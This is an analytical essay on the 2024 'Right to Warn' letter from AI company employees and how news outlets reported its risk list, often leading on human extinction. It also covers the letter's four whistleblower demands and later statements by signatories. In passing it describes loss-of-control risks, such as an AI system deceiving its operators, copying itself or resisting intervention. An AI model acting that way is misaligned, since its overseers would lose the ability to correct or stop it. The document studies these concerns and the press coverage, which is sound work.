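# How the Right to Warn letter's list of risks was reported as an extinction warning

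## What the letter said and what it asked for

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* is an open letter that thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published on 4 June 2024. They asked AI companies to let staff speak about the technology's risks without punishment. One sentence listed those risks, ranging from entrenched inequality to misinformation to a loss of control over AI that might end in human extinction. Some outlets ran headlines that named human extinction and none of the other listed risks, such as Fox Business' *OpenAI colleagues warn race for AI could lead to ‘human extinction’*.

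### The dispute at OpenAI

The letter followed a dispute over the contracts OpenAI gave departing staff. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had them sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a contract in which an employee promises not to criticise the company. Such an agreement goes further than an ordinary confidentiality agreement, which protects secrets, because it bars criticism even of things everybody knows. Piper wrote that even admitting the agreement existed would break it, in a passage reproduced by Willison (2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Secrecy agreements are common in the technology industry, but this threat to earned equity was unusual even there, according to IT Brew's *Sam Altman says he's embarrassed OpenAI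 threatened ex-employees into signing NDAs* (2024).

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, quit in April 2024 and refused to sign the company's exit paperwork. According to a New York Times story republished by the NZ Herald, he was prepared to forfeit his vested equity, which he put at about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth. He became one of the letter's organisers.

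OpenAI backed down within days. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised on 18 May and called the episode one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" in the job. On 23 May the company told former employees that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its exit paperwork and released former staff from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). When the letter appeared twelve days later, OpenAI had already conceded much of what the signatories demanded, at least for most of its own former staff.

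Eleven of the thirteen signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, as TIME reported. (The New York Times counted nine OpenAI insiders, but the letter lists eleven.) Four current and two former OpenAI employees signed anonymously. The five OpenAI signatories who gave their names, Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, had all left the company. Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. Kokotajlo said the current OpenAI staff feared retaliation. Three prominent computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

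### The risk list

The letter is 528 words long, excluding its title, names and references. It opens with the signatories' belief that AI could bring "unprecedented benefits to humanity". They then mention its "serious risks" and list them in the next sentence, which has 28 words, about 5% of the text. That sentence ends with the five-word extinction clause, "potentially resulting in human extinction", which is just under 1% of the text. The word "extinction" appears nowhere else in the body and once in the references. The four demands take up 220 words, or 42%.

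The word counts show that the signatories spent very little of the letter arguing that extinction is a danger, or even describing that danger. But word counts are a poor measure of importance, because a reader can reasonably give more weight to five words about the end of humanity than to fifty about reporting channels.

The first item on the list is "the further entrenchment of existing inequalities". The words "further" and "existing" refer to a problem that is already here and that AI may deepen. This is close to what critics of the industry call present harms, meaning damage that AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. The second item is "manipulation and misinformation". The signatories did not specify who manipulates whom, so the phrase covers both people who use AI to spread falsehoods and an AI system that manipulates its users.

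The third risk the letter lists is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system that acts on its own. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) describes it similarly and lists abilities that could lead to it: a system might deceive its operators, copy itself without help, or adapt when people try to intervene.

The words "range from" and "to" place these items on a spread without stating what it measures. A reader may well infer rising severity, and extinction is plainly the worst item on the list. But the sentence doesn't present extinction as the likeliest outcome, the most urgent, or the one that most troubled the signatories. It also gives no probabilities. People in the field often trade figures for p(doom), a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe for humanity, with no agreed definition of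 the catastrophe. The letter has no such figure, although at least one signatory had published a high one.

The extinction clause applies only to the third item, the loss of control of autonomous AI systems. It follows "autonomous AI systems" directly, with no comma, and does not refer to inequality or misinformation. The clause could describe either the loss of control or the systems themselves, but both are part of the third item. "Potentially" adds a second uncertainty, since losing control is itself only a risk and might or might not lead to extinction. The signatories did not claim that inequality or misinformation could end the species, or that a loss of control would.

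### Why the signatories wanted new protections

Right after listing the risks and citing references for them, the signatories wrote that they were "hopeful that these risks can be adequately mitigated", with guidance from scientists, policymakers and the public. "These risks" refers to the whole list, including extinction. But they argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" will not change that.

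The letter named no company at this point, but OpenAI had such a structure. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* described a nonprofit that governs the business and can override its for-profit interests. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI system able to do any intellectual task a person can.) In 2023 the board had fired Altman over concerns about his candour, and he was back within days. People who had watched this from inside might understandably put little faith in boards.

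The signatories then argued that the companies know a great deal that outsiders do not about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how large the various risks are. They wrote that companies had only weak duties to share some of this with governments, and no duty to share any of it with civil society. This was a fair description in mid-2024. TIME noted that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to disclose development and safety-testing plans to the Department of Commerce, but not to the public. The UK government had also said that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies, and that no outsider could verify the results.

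That leaves employees as some of the few people who could alert the public, but confidentiality agreements restricted what they could say. The signatories called ordinary whistleblower protections insufficient because they "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks in question are "not yet regulated". Those protections cover an employee who reports fraud, but they may not cover one who thinks a company has released a dangerous model after too little testing, if the release broke no law.

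Kokotajlo gave the New York Times an example of what could fall into this gap. He said he had been told that Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without approval from a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI, and that some OpenAI employees believed the product contained the unreleased model GPT-4. Microsoft disputed this and said the tests used no OpenAI models. Kokotajlo's account describes a breach of an arrangement between the two companies, and the NZ Herald's text of the story mentions no broken law. Lawrence Lessig, the legal scholar who advised the group without pay, likewise argued that protections typically apply to reports of illegal activity, whereas AI employees need to be able to discuss risks and potential harms.

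In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces workers' rights to organise, severely restricted non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements. But IT Brew pointed out that the decision does not cover supervisors. It is also often still unclear what such a clause forbids or whether a company could enforce it.

### The four demands

The first demand, which directly addressed the May dispute, was that companies should neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, nor punish such criticism by interfering with "any vested economic benefit". This went further than OpenAI's concession because it applied to every advanced AI company and made no exception for mutual agreements.

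Second, companies should provide a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. An OpenAI spokesperson, Lindsey Held, responded that the company already had avenues for concerns, including an anonymous integrity hotline. A hotline would meet the demand only if it also carried reports to regulators and outside experts, and callers could verify that it hid their identity.

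The third demand is for "a culture of open criticism", in which staff may raise concerns with the public as well, so long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.

The fourth is the most contentious and takes up 99 words, nearly half the length of all four. The signatories asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". They accepted that employees should not release confidential material unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process where one exists. Where none exists, they wanted employees to remain free to go to the public. The weak point is that the letter contains no test for whether a process is adequate or has failed, and no indication of who would decide. A company and a worried employee could easily disagree about both.

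The four demands contain the phrase "risk-related" six times but don't mention any particular risk. They would give an engineer who found that a system made biased decisions the same protection as one who feared extinction. Someone who thinks the extinction clause is nonsense could still support all four.

### The nine references

The signatories wrote that companies, governments and other experts had already acknowledged the risks on their list, and they backed this with nine short quotations, which appear in a copy of the letter printed from its website on 5 June 2024. For companies, they quoted OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) and a Google DeepMind blog post, Shevlane's *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (2023). For governments, they quoted the United States, the United Kingdom and the Bletchley Declaration, which countries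 endorsed at a British summit on AI safety in 2023. For other experts, they quoted the scholars of the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), the advocacy groups Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute in *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), and the signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (May 2023).

The table sorts the contents of each quotation by the items of the risk list.

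| Source of the quotation | Inequality or bias | Manipulation or misinformation | Loss of control | Other risks | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. OpenAI | – | – | – | misuse, drastic accidents, societal disruption | "existential" |
| 2. Anthropic | bias; changes to jobs and power structures | – | AI whose goals conflict with ours | toxicity, unreliability, dishonesty | – |
| 3. Shevlane (Google DeepMind) | – | deception, manipulation | harmful actions that nobody intended | cyberattacks, weapons | – |
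| 4. US government | discrimination, bias, displaced workers | disinformation | – | fraud, less competition, national security | – |
| 5. UK government | power in the hands of a few | disinformation | – | cyberattacks, chemical weapons, loss of trust | – |
| 6. Bletchley Declaration | – | – | – | cybersecurity, biotechnology, "catastrophic" harm | – |
| 7. FAccT | biased algorithms in healthcare | manipulation, misinformation | – | – | – |
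| 8. Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute | bias, lost jobs | disinformation | – | democratic erosion, "larger-scale risks" | – |
| 9. Center for AI Safety | – | – | – | – | "extinction" |

Five of the nine quotations mention inequality or bias, and five mention manipulation or misinformation. Only the last quotation contains the word "extinction". OpenAI's uses "existential", which people in the field also apply to a permanent ruin of humanity's prospects short of extinction. The quotations from the US government and FAccT concern mostly present harms, and the full FAccT statement never mentions extinction. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* contrasted the FAccT statement's focus on current harms with the Center for AI Safety's statement from a few weeks earlier, and the letter's signatories cited both statements.

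The letter's risk list links loss of control to extinction, but none of its nine quotations does. Some of the documents quoted come much closer, in more alarming passages that the signatories left out. Just after the quoted passage, Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute warn that people may struggle to control very capable AI, "with potentially existential consequences". A few lines below one of the passages quoted from the UK government, the same paragraph reports a concern among some experts that humanity could lose control of advanced systems, perhaps permanently. The UK government's press release on the Bletchley Declaration also mentions "unintended issues of control".

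The signatories did not always quote carefully. The OpenAI quotation joins two sentences that are many paragraphs apart in the original, so "these risks" seems to refer to misuse, accidents and societal disruption. OpenAI was referring to the risks of AGI and its successors, which it said some people in the field consider fictitious. The Google DeepMind quotation is a paraphrase inside quotation marks. Shevlane wrote that certain dangerous abilities were "plausible (though uncertain)", and the signatories left out "though uncertain", which makes the company sound a little surer than it was.

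The ninth reference is a single 22-word sentence calling for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It mentions no mechanism, such as loss of control. The Center for AI Safety explained that it can be difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and that it wanted to open up the discussion. Bengio, Hinton and Russell signed the statement a year before they endorsed the letter. Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief executives of the three companies that the letter's signatories quoted, also signed it.

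## How headlines and news stories changed the list

### How many headlines led on extinction

The word "extinction" was rare in the largest available set of headlines on the letter. Techmeme, which groups headlines about the same technology news, listed about 35 with the New York Times story that first publicised the letter. Only one of them, from the business and technology site Verdict, contained the word. Most of the others led with whistleblower protection or unspecified risks.

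The headline of Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) ended with "Protect AI whistleblowers". The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*, a Zimbabwean reprint of a Bloomberg story, also put the demand for protections first. MacRumors' *OpenAI Employees Warn of Advanced AI Dangers* (2024) and Reuters' *OpenAI, Google DeepMind's current and former employees warn about AI risks* (2024) mentioned dangers or risks without naming any.

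Other headlines focused on how the companies behaved. The New York Times ran *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance*, and AFP ran *OpenAI insiders blast lack of AI transparency* (2024). Some headlines fit two categories, so sorting them involves judgement. The Washington Post's, for example, was "AI employees warn of technology's dangers, call for sweeping company changes", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI, Anthropic & Google DeepMind employees warn about AI risks* (2024).

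None of these headlines mentions inequality or misinformation, and neither do the extinction headlines discussed below. Editors usually named no particular risk, but when they did pick one from the letter's list, they picked extinction.

The 3% figure is a poor guide to how many people saw an extinction headline. Techmeme favours technology outlets, whose editors may care more about employment contracts at AI companies than editors at general newspapers. Its list also weights every headline equally, so Daring Fireball's *Open Letter From AI Researchers* (2024), a blog post that quoted the letter and pointed readers to Techmeme's list, counts as much as the New York Times story. A news agency's headline can also run in many places at once.

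Techmeme's list also omitted several extinction headlines. Adding only those would skew the count, because the list omitted other headlines too, many of which may not have mentioned extinction. So there is good evidence that extinction headlines were a small minority among technology outlets, but no reliable figure for the press as a whole.

### The extinction headlines

The Verdict story was Robson's *OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff warn AI may lead to human extinction* (2024). Two headlines from outside Techmeme's list were Fox Business's *OpenAI colleagues warn race for AI could lead to 'human extinction'* and Digital Trends' *AI researchers warn of 'human extinction' threat without further oversight*. The Tom's Guide headline, *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*, also included the phrase "urging better whistleblower protections". Judging by the story's web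 address, VentureBeat's headline also mentioned both extinction and the demand for whistleblower protections.

| Outlet | Uncertainty in the headline | Demand in the headline | Risk list in the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict (Robson) | "may" | no, but the subheading has it | loss of control missing |
| Fox Business | "could" | no | quoted in full |
| Digital Trends | "threat" | no, only "oversight" | first two items paraphrased, third quoted |
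| Tom’s Guide | "risk" | yes | all three items paraphrased |
| VentureBeat | unclear | yes | quoted in full, with the whole letter |

The first four headlines all kept some uncertainty about extinction. The list of risks was shortened mostly in the headlines, and four of the five stories contain all of it. Fox Business quoted it in the third paragraph, after two short ones.

Fox Business did a worse job of reporting the demands. Its headline doesn't indicate that the signatories had asked for anything, and the story doesn't describe any of their four demands. The story reports that OpenAI said it agreed with "the letter's call for government regulation", but the letter contains no such call. The signatories complained that governments had no effective oversight of AI companies, yet they addressed all four demands to the companies.

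The Fox Business headline also blames the "race for AI", but the letter never mentions a race. That idea came from Kokotajlo, who told the New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing to be there first". The headline combined the letter's worst outcome with one signatory's explanation from an interview, and attributed both to "OpenAI colleagues" in general.

Digital Trends' headline implied a different remedy from the one the signatories proposed. A reader might take "without further oversight" to mean that the signatories wanted new regulators or inspections. The end of the story corrects this by listing three of their four demands, omitting only the culture of open criticism.

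Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University who directs a centre on the safety of machine intelligence, wrote in *The Open Letter* that he had expected the signatories of the Right to Warn letter to detail the dangers of AI. He found it "baffling" that the letter was instead about regulations and non-disclosure agreements. He listed the "real dangers" as bias and inequalities, misinformation and loss of control over autonomous systems, which is the letter's list without the extinction clause. His criticism is harsh, since the signatories were trying to make it easier to speak about those dangers. But he described the balance of the text more accurately than the extinction headlines did.

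The New York Post published nearly the same text under two very different headlines. The online headline was *Employees claim OpenAI, Google ignoring risks of AI*, followed by a call for the companies to give staff a "right to warn" the public. Barrabi's print version, on 5 June, was headlined *DOOMSD(A.I.) ALERT*, with a smaller line underneath about protecting humanity. The print headline doesn't contain the word "extinction", but "doomsday" suggests much the same thing.

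Both versions of the Post's story list misinformation and inequality and then quote the letter on loss of control and extinction. The contrast came from the headlines, which editors usually write, so anyone studying only the articles would miss it. Both versions introduce the last item with "and even", as Digital Trends did, where the letter has only "to". The journalists' "even" marks extinction as the most startling item, which is a fair reading, but the letter itself doesn't add that emphasis.

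### How the wording changed inside the stories

Reuters distorted the list the most, although its headline was one of the mildest and mentioned only "AI risks". Its story rearranged the risks, putting misinformation first, then "the loss of independent AI systems", and finally "the deepening of existing inequalities, which could result in 'human extinction.'"

The letter lists inequality first and links extinction only to loss of control. Reuters moved inequality to the end, right beside extinction. A reader could conclude that deepening inequality might wipe out humanity, or that every item on the list might, though the signatories claimed neither.

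Reuters also changed the meaning of the item that the letter does connect to extinction. The signatories wrote of "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems", but Reuters wrote "the loss of independent AI systems", which sounds as if the systems might be lost. Readers who saw only the Reuters version could not tell how AI could lead to human extinction.

The order of the items mattered more than the grammar here. MacRumors used very similar wording, ending its list with "which the letter says could lead to human extinction". But it kept the letter's order, so those words directly follow loss of control and most readers would connect the two. The New York Post put misinformation before inequality, but this did not mislead readers because it kept loss of control and extinction together in one quotation.

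Verdict went further than Reuters. Robson wrote that unregulated AI could spread misinformation and increase inequalities, "which could ultimately lead to eventual 'human extinction'". This version omits loss of control and presents misinformation and inequality as possible causes of extinction, whereas the letter lists them as separate risks and doesn't connect them to extinction.

Robson very probably took this from Reuters. Both stories mention "unregulated AI" and the "financial motives" of AI companies, phrases that are not in the letter, and both put misinformation before inequality. Robson also gave the number of signatories as 11, which was Reuters' count for OpenAI alone, before it added two from Google DeepMind. But he quoted passages of the letter that are missing from the Reuters story, including most of the third demand, so he seems to have had access to the letter's wording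 as well and could have checked the sentence against it.

The Washington Post instead used a much milder term than extinction. The version republished by Stars and Stripes (2024) said that AI could "allow AI systems to become autonomous and cause significant death". The same phrase appears in another edition of the story, Verma and Tiku's *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology’s dangers*. "Significant death" could describe a disaster that kills thousands and leaves billions alive. The Post also presented autonomy itself as the problem, whereas the signatories treated autonomous systems as a given and worried about losing control of them.

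The Post reported the letter's demands in full but weakened its gravest risk, which is evidence that the press didn't simply exaggerate the letter.

The table compares what each text presents as a possible cause of extinction.

| Text | Third item of the list | Possible cause of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* | "loss of control of autonomous AI systems" | loss of control |
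| AFP | quoted exactly | loss of control |
| MacRumors | repeated almost exactly | loss of control |
| Reuters | "loss of independent AI systems" | inequality, or every item |
| Verdict (Robson) | missing | misinformation and inequality |
| Washington Post (Verma and Tiku) | systems "become autonomous" | none, since "significant death" replaces extinction |

The Reuters sentence spread widely. The copy on the financial site Investing.com still contains it, despite a note saying the story was updated about five hours after publication. Vietnam's Tuoi Tre News reprinted the story the next day with the sentence unchanged. In CGTN's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind's current and former staff warn of AI risks* (2024), an editor at the Chinese broadcaster rephrased the preceding description of the signatories and their complaint about profit, but left the faulty sentence alone.

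Neither these copies nor the Verdict story has a correction. People Matters' *Ex-employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind warn of AI catastrophe* also seems to draw on Reuters, because it includes the same unrelated news about five influence operations that OpenAI had disrupted. Its headline replaced "AI risks" with "AI catastrophe".

Haste explains much of the change to the letter's list of three risks at least as well as a taste for drama does, because reporters also made mistakes that had nothing to do with extinction. AFP counted 16 signatories, perhaps by adding the three endorsers to the 13 who signed. The Washington Post and the New York Post both included current Anthropic staff among the signatories, although the only one with a link to Anthropic was Neel Nanda, who used to work there. Daring Fireball described all seven named signatories as former employees, but Nanda still worked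 at Google DeepMind.

### One person's views credited to the group

Some accounts attributed one person's opinion to everyone who signed the letter. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor that uses AI to write summaries. One summary, *OpenAI Employees Warn of Existential AI Risk and Demand Safety Oversight* (2024), attributes an estimate of "up to a 70% chance of catastrophic or extinction-level harm" to a group of OpenAI staff. The 70% figure was Kokotajlo's own, and the letter contains no probability.

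In a photo caption, the print edition of the New York Post similarly reported that the whistleblowers believe AI "poses a greater threat to humanity's survival than climate change". The letter doesn't mention climate change. In the story itself, Barrabi correctly attributed the comparison to Geoffrey Hinton, who had called the threat "more urgent" the year before. Hinton endorsed the letter but was not one of its thirteen signatories, and a more urgent threat is not necessarily a greater one.

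Two Democratic members of Congress made the same kind of mistake without mentioning extinction. In a letter to Sam Altman, Warren and Trahan (2024) wrote that the group had published an open letter announcing they had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". Those words are not in the open letter, but they closely match Kokotajlo's explanation of why he resigned. Warren and Trahan presented the open letter as a statement of lost confidence in one company, although the signatories had addressed their demands to every company building advanced AI.

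All three examples made the group sound more united than the letter's text supports. The thirteen signatories agreed on a 528-word letter, but they did not all agree with Kokotajlo's probability estimate or his reasons for leaving OpenAI, and one of them still worked openly for Google DeepMind.

### How later accounts recall the letter

At least one detailed later account, AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, quotes all three risks. AIWI supports AI whistleblowers, and its case study covers events up to January 2026. The case study also summarises the letter's four demands and is mostly about non-disparagement agreements, company policies and new laws.

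AIWI credits the wider dispute with influencing the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, and the whistleblower protections in California's SB 53, which became law that September. AIWI helps whistleblowers, so it has an obvious reason to emphasise this side of the letter. Still, its emphasis is closer to the original text than Verdict's or Fox Business's, because the demands take up far more of the letter than extinction does.

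In July 2026 a much larger group of AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with more than 1,000 signatories. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research, and warns that AI might advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". This warning is close to the third item on the 2024 list, but the statement never mentions extinction.

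The new statement was an obvious occasion to recall the old letter, but two prominent news stories about the statement mentioned neither the letter nor extinction. These were *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story republished by ABC7 Los Angeles, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), written for Fortune.

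The new signatories left out extinction, but a headline still simplified their position. They wanted the ability to slow AI development if it became necessary, and Nolan reported that they were not asking any company to slow down at the moment. Her headline accordingly mentioned help with "building an AI slowdown plan". CNN left out the condition and described them in its headline as "calling for a slowdown".

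The omission may also have helped the statement gain support. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he would have been more explicit about existential risks, but he praised the statement as about as strong as it could be without losing signatories. He counted leaving out the full scale of the threat among its "key moves". The thirteen signatories of 2024 had included the five words about extinction, so a headline writer who wanted the most dramatic risk could take it directly from their list.

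## What the signatories believed, and whether leading on extinction was fair

### The 70% estimate

Some of the extinction coverage came from an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo rather than from the letter. The New York Times story that broke the news never quoted the risk list. In the text republished by the NZ Herald, AI's potential to "wipe out humanity" appears only as an example of the doomsday scenarios that critics associate with effective altruism, a movement some of the former employees had ties to. But the story also reported Kokotajlo's estimate of a 70% chance that advanced AI will "destroy or catastrophically harm humanity".

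Some outlets kept both halves of that phrase. The New York Post wrote "destroy or severely harm humanity", and the technology site Futurism used "Destroy or Catastrophically Harm Humanity" in its headline, which the aggregator Best of AI (2024) reproduced. The aggregator's own summary softened the claim to a 70% chance of "significant harm".

Windows Central's *Will AI end humanity?* cited Futurism but dropped the second half. According to its story, Kokotajlo claims "there's a 70% chance AI will end humanity". The subheading above this referred to "inevitable doom", although a 70% chance doesn't make something inevitable. The term p(doom) probably caused the omission. The New York Times had used it for the wider phrase, but Windows Central defined it as the probability that AI will lead to "the end of humanity", which makes every p(doom) an estimate of extinction.

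Catastrophic harm is a much wider category than extinction. Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher, separates "dying" from "having a bad future" in a post copied at Longterm Wiki. He thinks there is a good chance of bad futures in which people survive, such as one where AI systems take over but don't kill everyone. Kokotajlo's 70% covered both kinds of outcome, so it only sets an upper limit on his estimate for extinction. If he thought half of these catastrophes would kill everyone, his figure for extinction would be 35%, and if he thought a tenth would, it would be 7%. The New York Times story doesn't give the share.

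Windows Central correctly attributed the number to Kokotajlo, but the OECD's incident monitor credited it to a group of OpenAI staff. The other signatories did not endorse his estimate by signing the letter.

### What Kokotajlo has said since

Kokotajlo's number was still causing confusion two years later. In March 2026, gentic.news' *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Daniel Kokotajlo Puts 70% Probability on AI-Caused Human Extinction* (2026), a story labelled as AI-generated, added a deadline of 2029 in its headline, but its summary says "approximately five years", which would be 2031.

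In July 2026 he appeared on the popular podcast The Diary Of A CEO, in an episode called *OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks* (2026). The episode's title and description use the same number for three different claims. The full title mentions a 70% chance of AI "going horribly wrong". The description gives a 70% chance of human extinction and, a few lines later, odds of "catastrophe as high as 70%".

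Hamamoto (2026), in *Don't misread what the 70% means*, reports that Kokotajlo corrected himself during the interview, saying the 70% was for a very large catastrophe in which AI systems take control, with extinction only one possibility. Hamamoto works for a company that sells AI services, and he relied on a transcript and had AI help with the article, so his account isn't an ideal source. But it agrees with the original 2024 wording and with what Kokotajlo told another podcast, 80,000 Hours, later the same month.

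In that interview, published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he thought it "more likely than not under current conditions" that AI systems would turn on people. His group, the AI Futures Project, wants the United States and China to agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Even if they did, he expects roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, and his group gives such a deal only a 5–20% chance. He also worries that a few chief executives or a president could use AI to take power and that the United States might stop being a democracy, a kind of catastrophe people could live through.

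So he remains extremely pessimistic. The headlines that presented his estimate as an extinction forecast misreported which outcomes it covered, but they were right that he was frightened.

### What the other signatories said they were doing

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced several signatories' public statements in *OpenAI #8*. Kokotajlo's statement on 4 June was milder than his interview. He wrote, without giving a probability, that AI systems could be "destabilizing in the short term and catastrophic in the long term". He said the group was asking for "a broader commitment to transparency from the labs".

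Neel Nanda wrote that he did not currently have anything to warn about at his present or former employers, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and no specific criticism of how they treated whistleblowers. He signed because he believed that AGI "could pose an existential threat" and that any company trying to build it had to earn the public's trust. He also wanted to make clear that the letter wasn't just about OpenAI. Although he took the danger seriously, a headline about OpenAI insiders warning of extinction fits him badly, since he worked for a competitor and was not warning about anything he had seen.

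Jacob Hilton mostly wrote about whether AI companies keep their promises. He argued that outsiders have no good way to check the voluntary commitments these companies use to reassure the public. His example was OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's plan for handling severe risks from its models. He called it thorough but feared that commercial pressure could leave the teams too little time to carry it out. An employee who noticed that the work was being rushed could complain only to the company.

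Hilton also described a threat in the contracts people signed when they joined OpenAI, not in the exit paperwork that had caused the dispute in May. Staff could lose their vested equity if the company fired them for "cause", which included a breach of confidentiality. He credited OpenAI with recently withdrawing this clause, but employees could still fear that the company would fire and sue them.

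William Saunders had signed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, and he told TIME that giving the interview might cost him equity worth millions of dollars. His main complaint was that companies building AGI "are not really accountable to anyone". He had joined OpenAI hoping it would address how much influence people still have if a machine can do their jobs, and whether democracy can survive. These concerns are much closer to the risk of inequality listed in the letter than to extinction.

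Three months later Saunders told a US Senate subcommittee what frightened him. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) he wrote that he thought AGI could plausibly arrive in as little as three years and would radically change the economy and employment. He warned of AI systems that carry out cyberattacks on their own or help people create new biological weapons. He also described poor security at OpenAI, where for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4.

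He also testified about loss of control. "No one knows how to ensure that AGI systems will be safe and controlled", he told the senators, and he called the prospect of improvising a solution "terrifying". He asked for legal protection for whistleblowers, a clear point of contact in government, and outside testing of AI systems before and after release. The word "extinction" appears in his testimony only in the attached copy of the letter.

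None of these four men used the word "extinction" in the statements described here. Kokotajlo and Saunders wrote of catastrophe and Nanda of an existential threat, so they weren't hiding the worst outcomes. But when they explained in their own words why they had signed or what should change, they talked mostly about trust, oversight and the freedom to speak.

### Why the list was so broad

The signatories may have listed such different risks to unite people who worry about different harms. Hilton came closest to confirming this. He did not think the issues were "specific to any one flavor of risk or harm", and he hoped for support from "the FAccT, open source and catastrophic risk communities". FAccT researchers mostly study present harms.

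But Hilton was describing the call for protection, and he didn't explain how the group had chosen the items on the list, so the idea that the list was meant to build a coalition is an inference. Another explanation, which could also be true, is that the thirteen signatories had different worries and wrote a sentence they could all sign.

### Critics of the letter itself

Casey Newton, a technology journalist, found the letter thin. In Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), he wrote that anyone hoping for "jaw-dropping allegations" would probably be disappointed. The New York Times story contained just one specific complaint from Kokotajlo, about Microsoft's tests of Bing, and Microsoft denied it. Newton also thought people who sign such letters fail to connect their fears to the companies' products and decisions, and have little to say about what safe development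 would involve.

He expected the letter to be "a Rorschach test for whoever reads it". Readers who already feared that AI could destroy humanity would welcome the evidence that some insiders agreed, while sceptics would see the "AI doomers" again predicting disaster without evidence.

Newton is right that the letter is vague. The signatories wrote only a few words about each risk and described no incident. But they were asking for permission to give the kind of detail he found lacking, and he acknowledged that their agreements with the companies might explain why the charges seemed so thin. He ended by supporting their right to speak.

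Hammond, who had wanted a letter about the dangers themselves, was less patient. He thought the former employees should speak out and accept the consequences, since they were clever and could write books and find other work. This was unfair to Kokotajlo, who had been prepared to give up most of his net worth, and to Saunders, who was taking a similar risk by talking to TIME. The advice is also easier for former employees to follow than for the four current OpenAI staff who had signed anonymously.

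The harshest criticism came from Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI. He supported whistleblower protections in principle but called the fourth demand "obviously crazy". He thought it would let safety staff release confidential information whenever they personally judged it right, and that colleagues would respond by keeping them out of sensitive meetings. He would have preferred a narrower request to protect staff who discuss risks without revealing confidential material.

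Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed about the meetings. She wrote that her colleagues had asked for her ethical concerns before launches, knowing that she might delay or stop one. Mowshowitz thought Achiam exaggerated, but agreed that the fourth demand went too far and might do more harm than good.

Achiam also wrote that AI staff had always been free to worry about AGI in public, with their leaders' support, and had been "talking about p(doom) nonstop". He said the only thing they could not do was share confidential information. Mowshowitz doubted that they had been that free. But to the extent that Achiam was right, the extinction headlines focused on something these employees could already say.

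### Was it fair to lead on extinction?

The simplest defence of the extinction headlines is that extinction is by far the worst risk on the list, so even a small chance of it would matter enormously. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares a one-in-ten risk to a warning from Boeing's head of safety, just before takeoff, that the next generation of aircraft has the same odds of catastrophe. Most passengers would want to hear about that danger first, and the same reasoning supports putting extinction ahead of the signatories' employment terms in a headline.

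Editors had good reason to mention extinction prominently. The signatories didn't rank the risks, but human extinction is plainly worse than misinformation. The letter does mention extinction as a risk, and the main headlines about extinction kept a word such as "may", "could" or "risk".

The order of the list is a weaker argument for leading on extinction. Extinction comes last, where writers often put what they most want readers to remember, and the signatories could probably have guessed that journalists would notice it. But the range begins with inequality, and if being at one end were enough to justify a headline, "AI staff warn of deeper inequality" would have been just as good.

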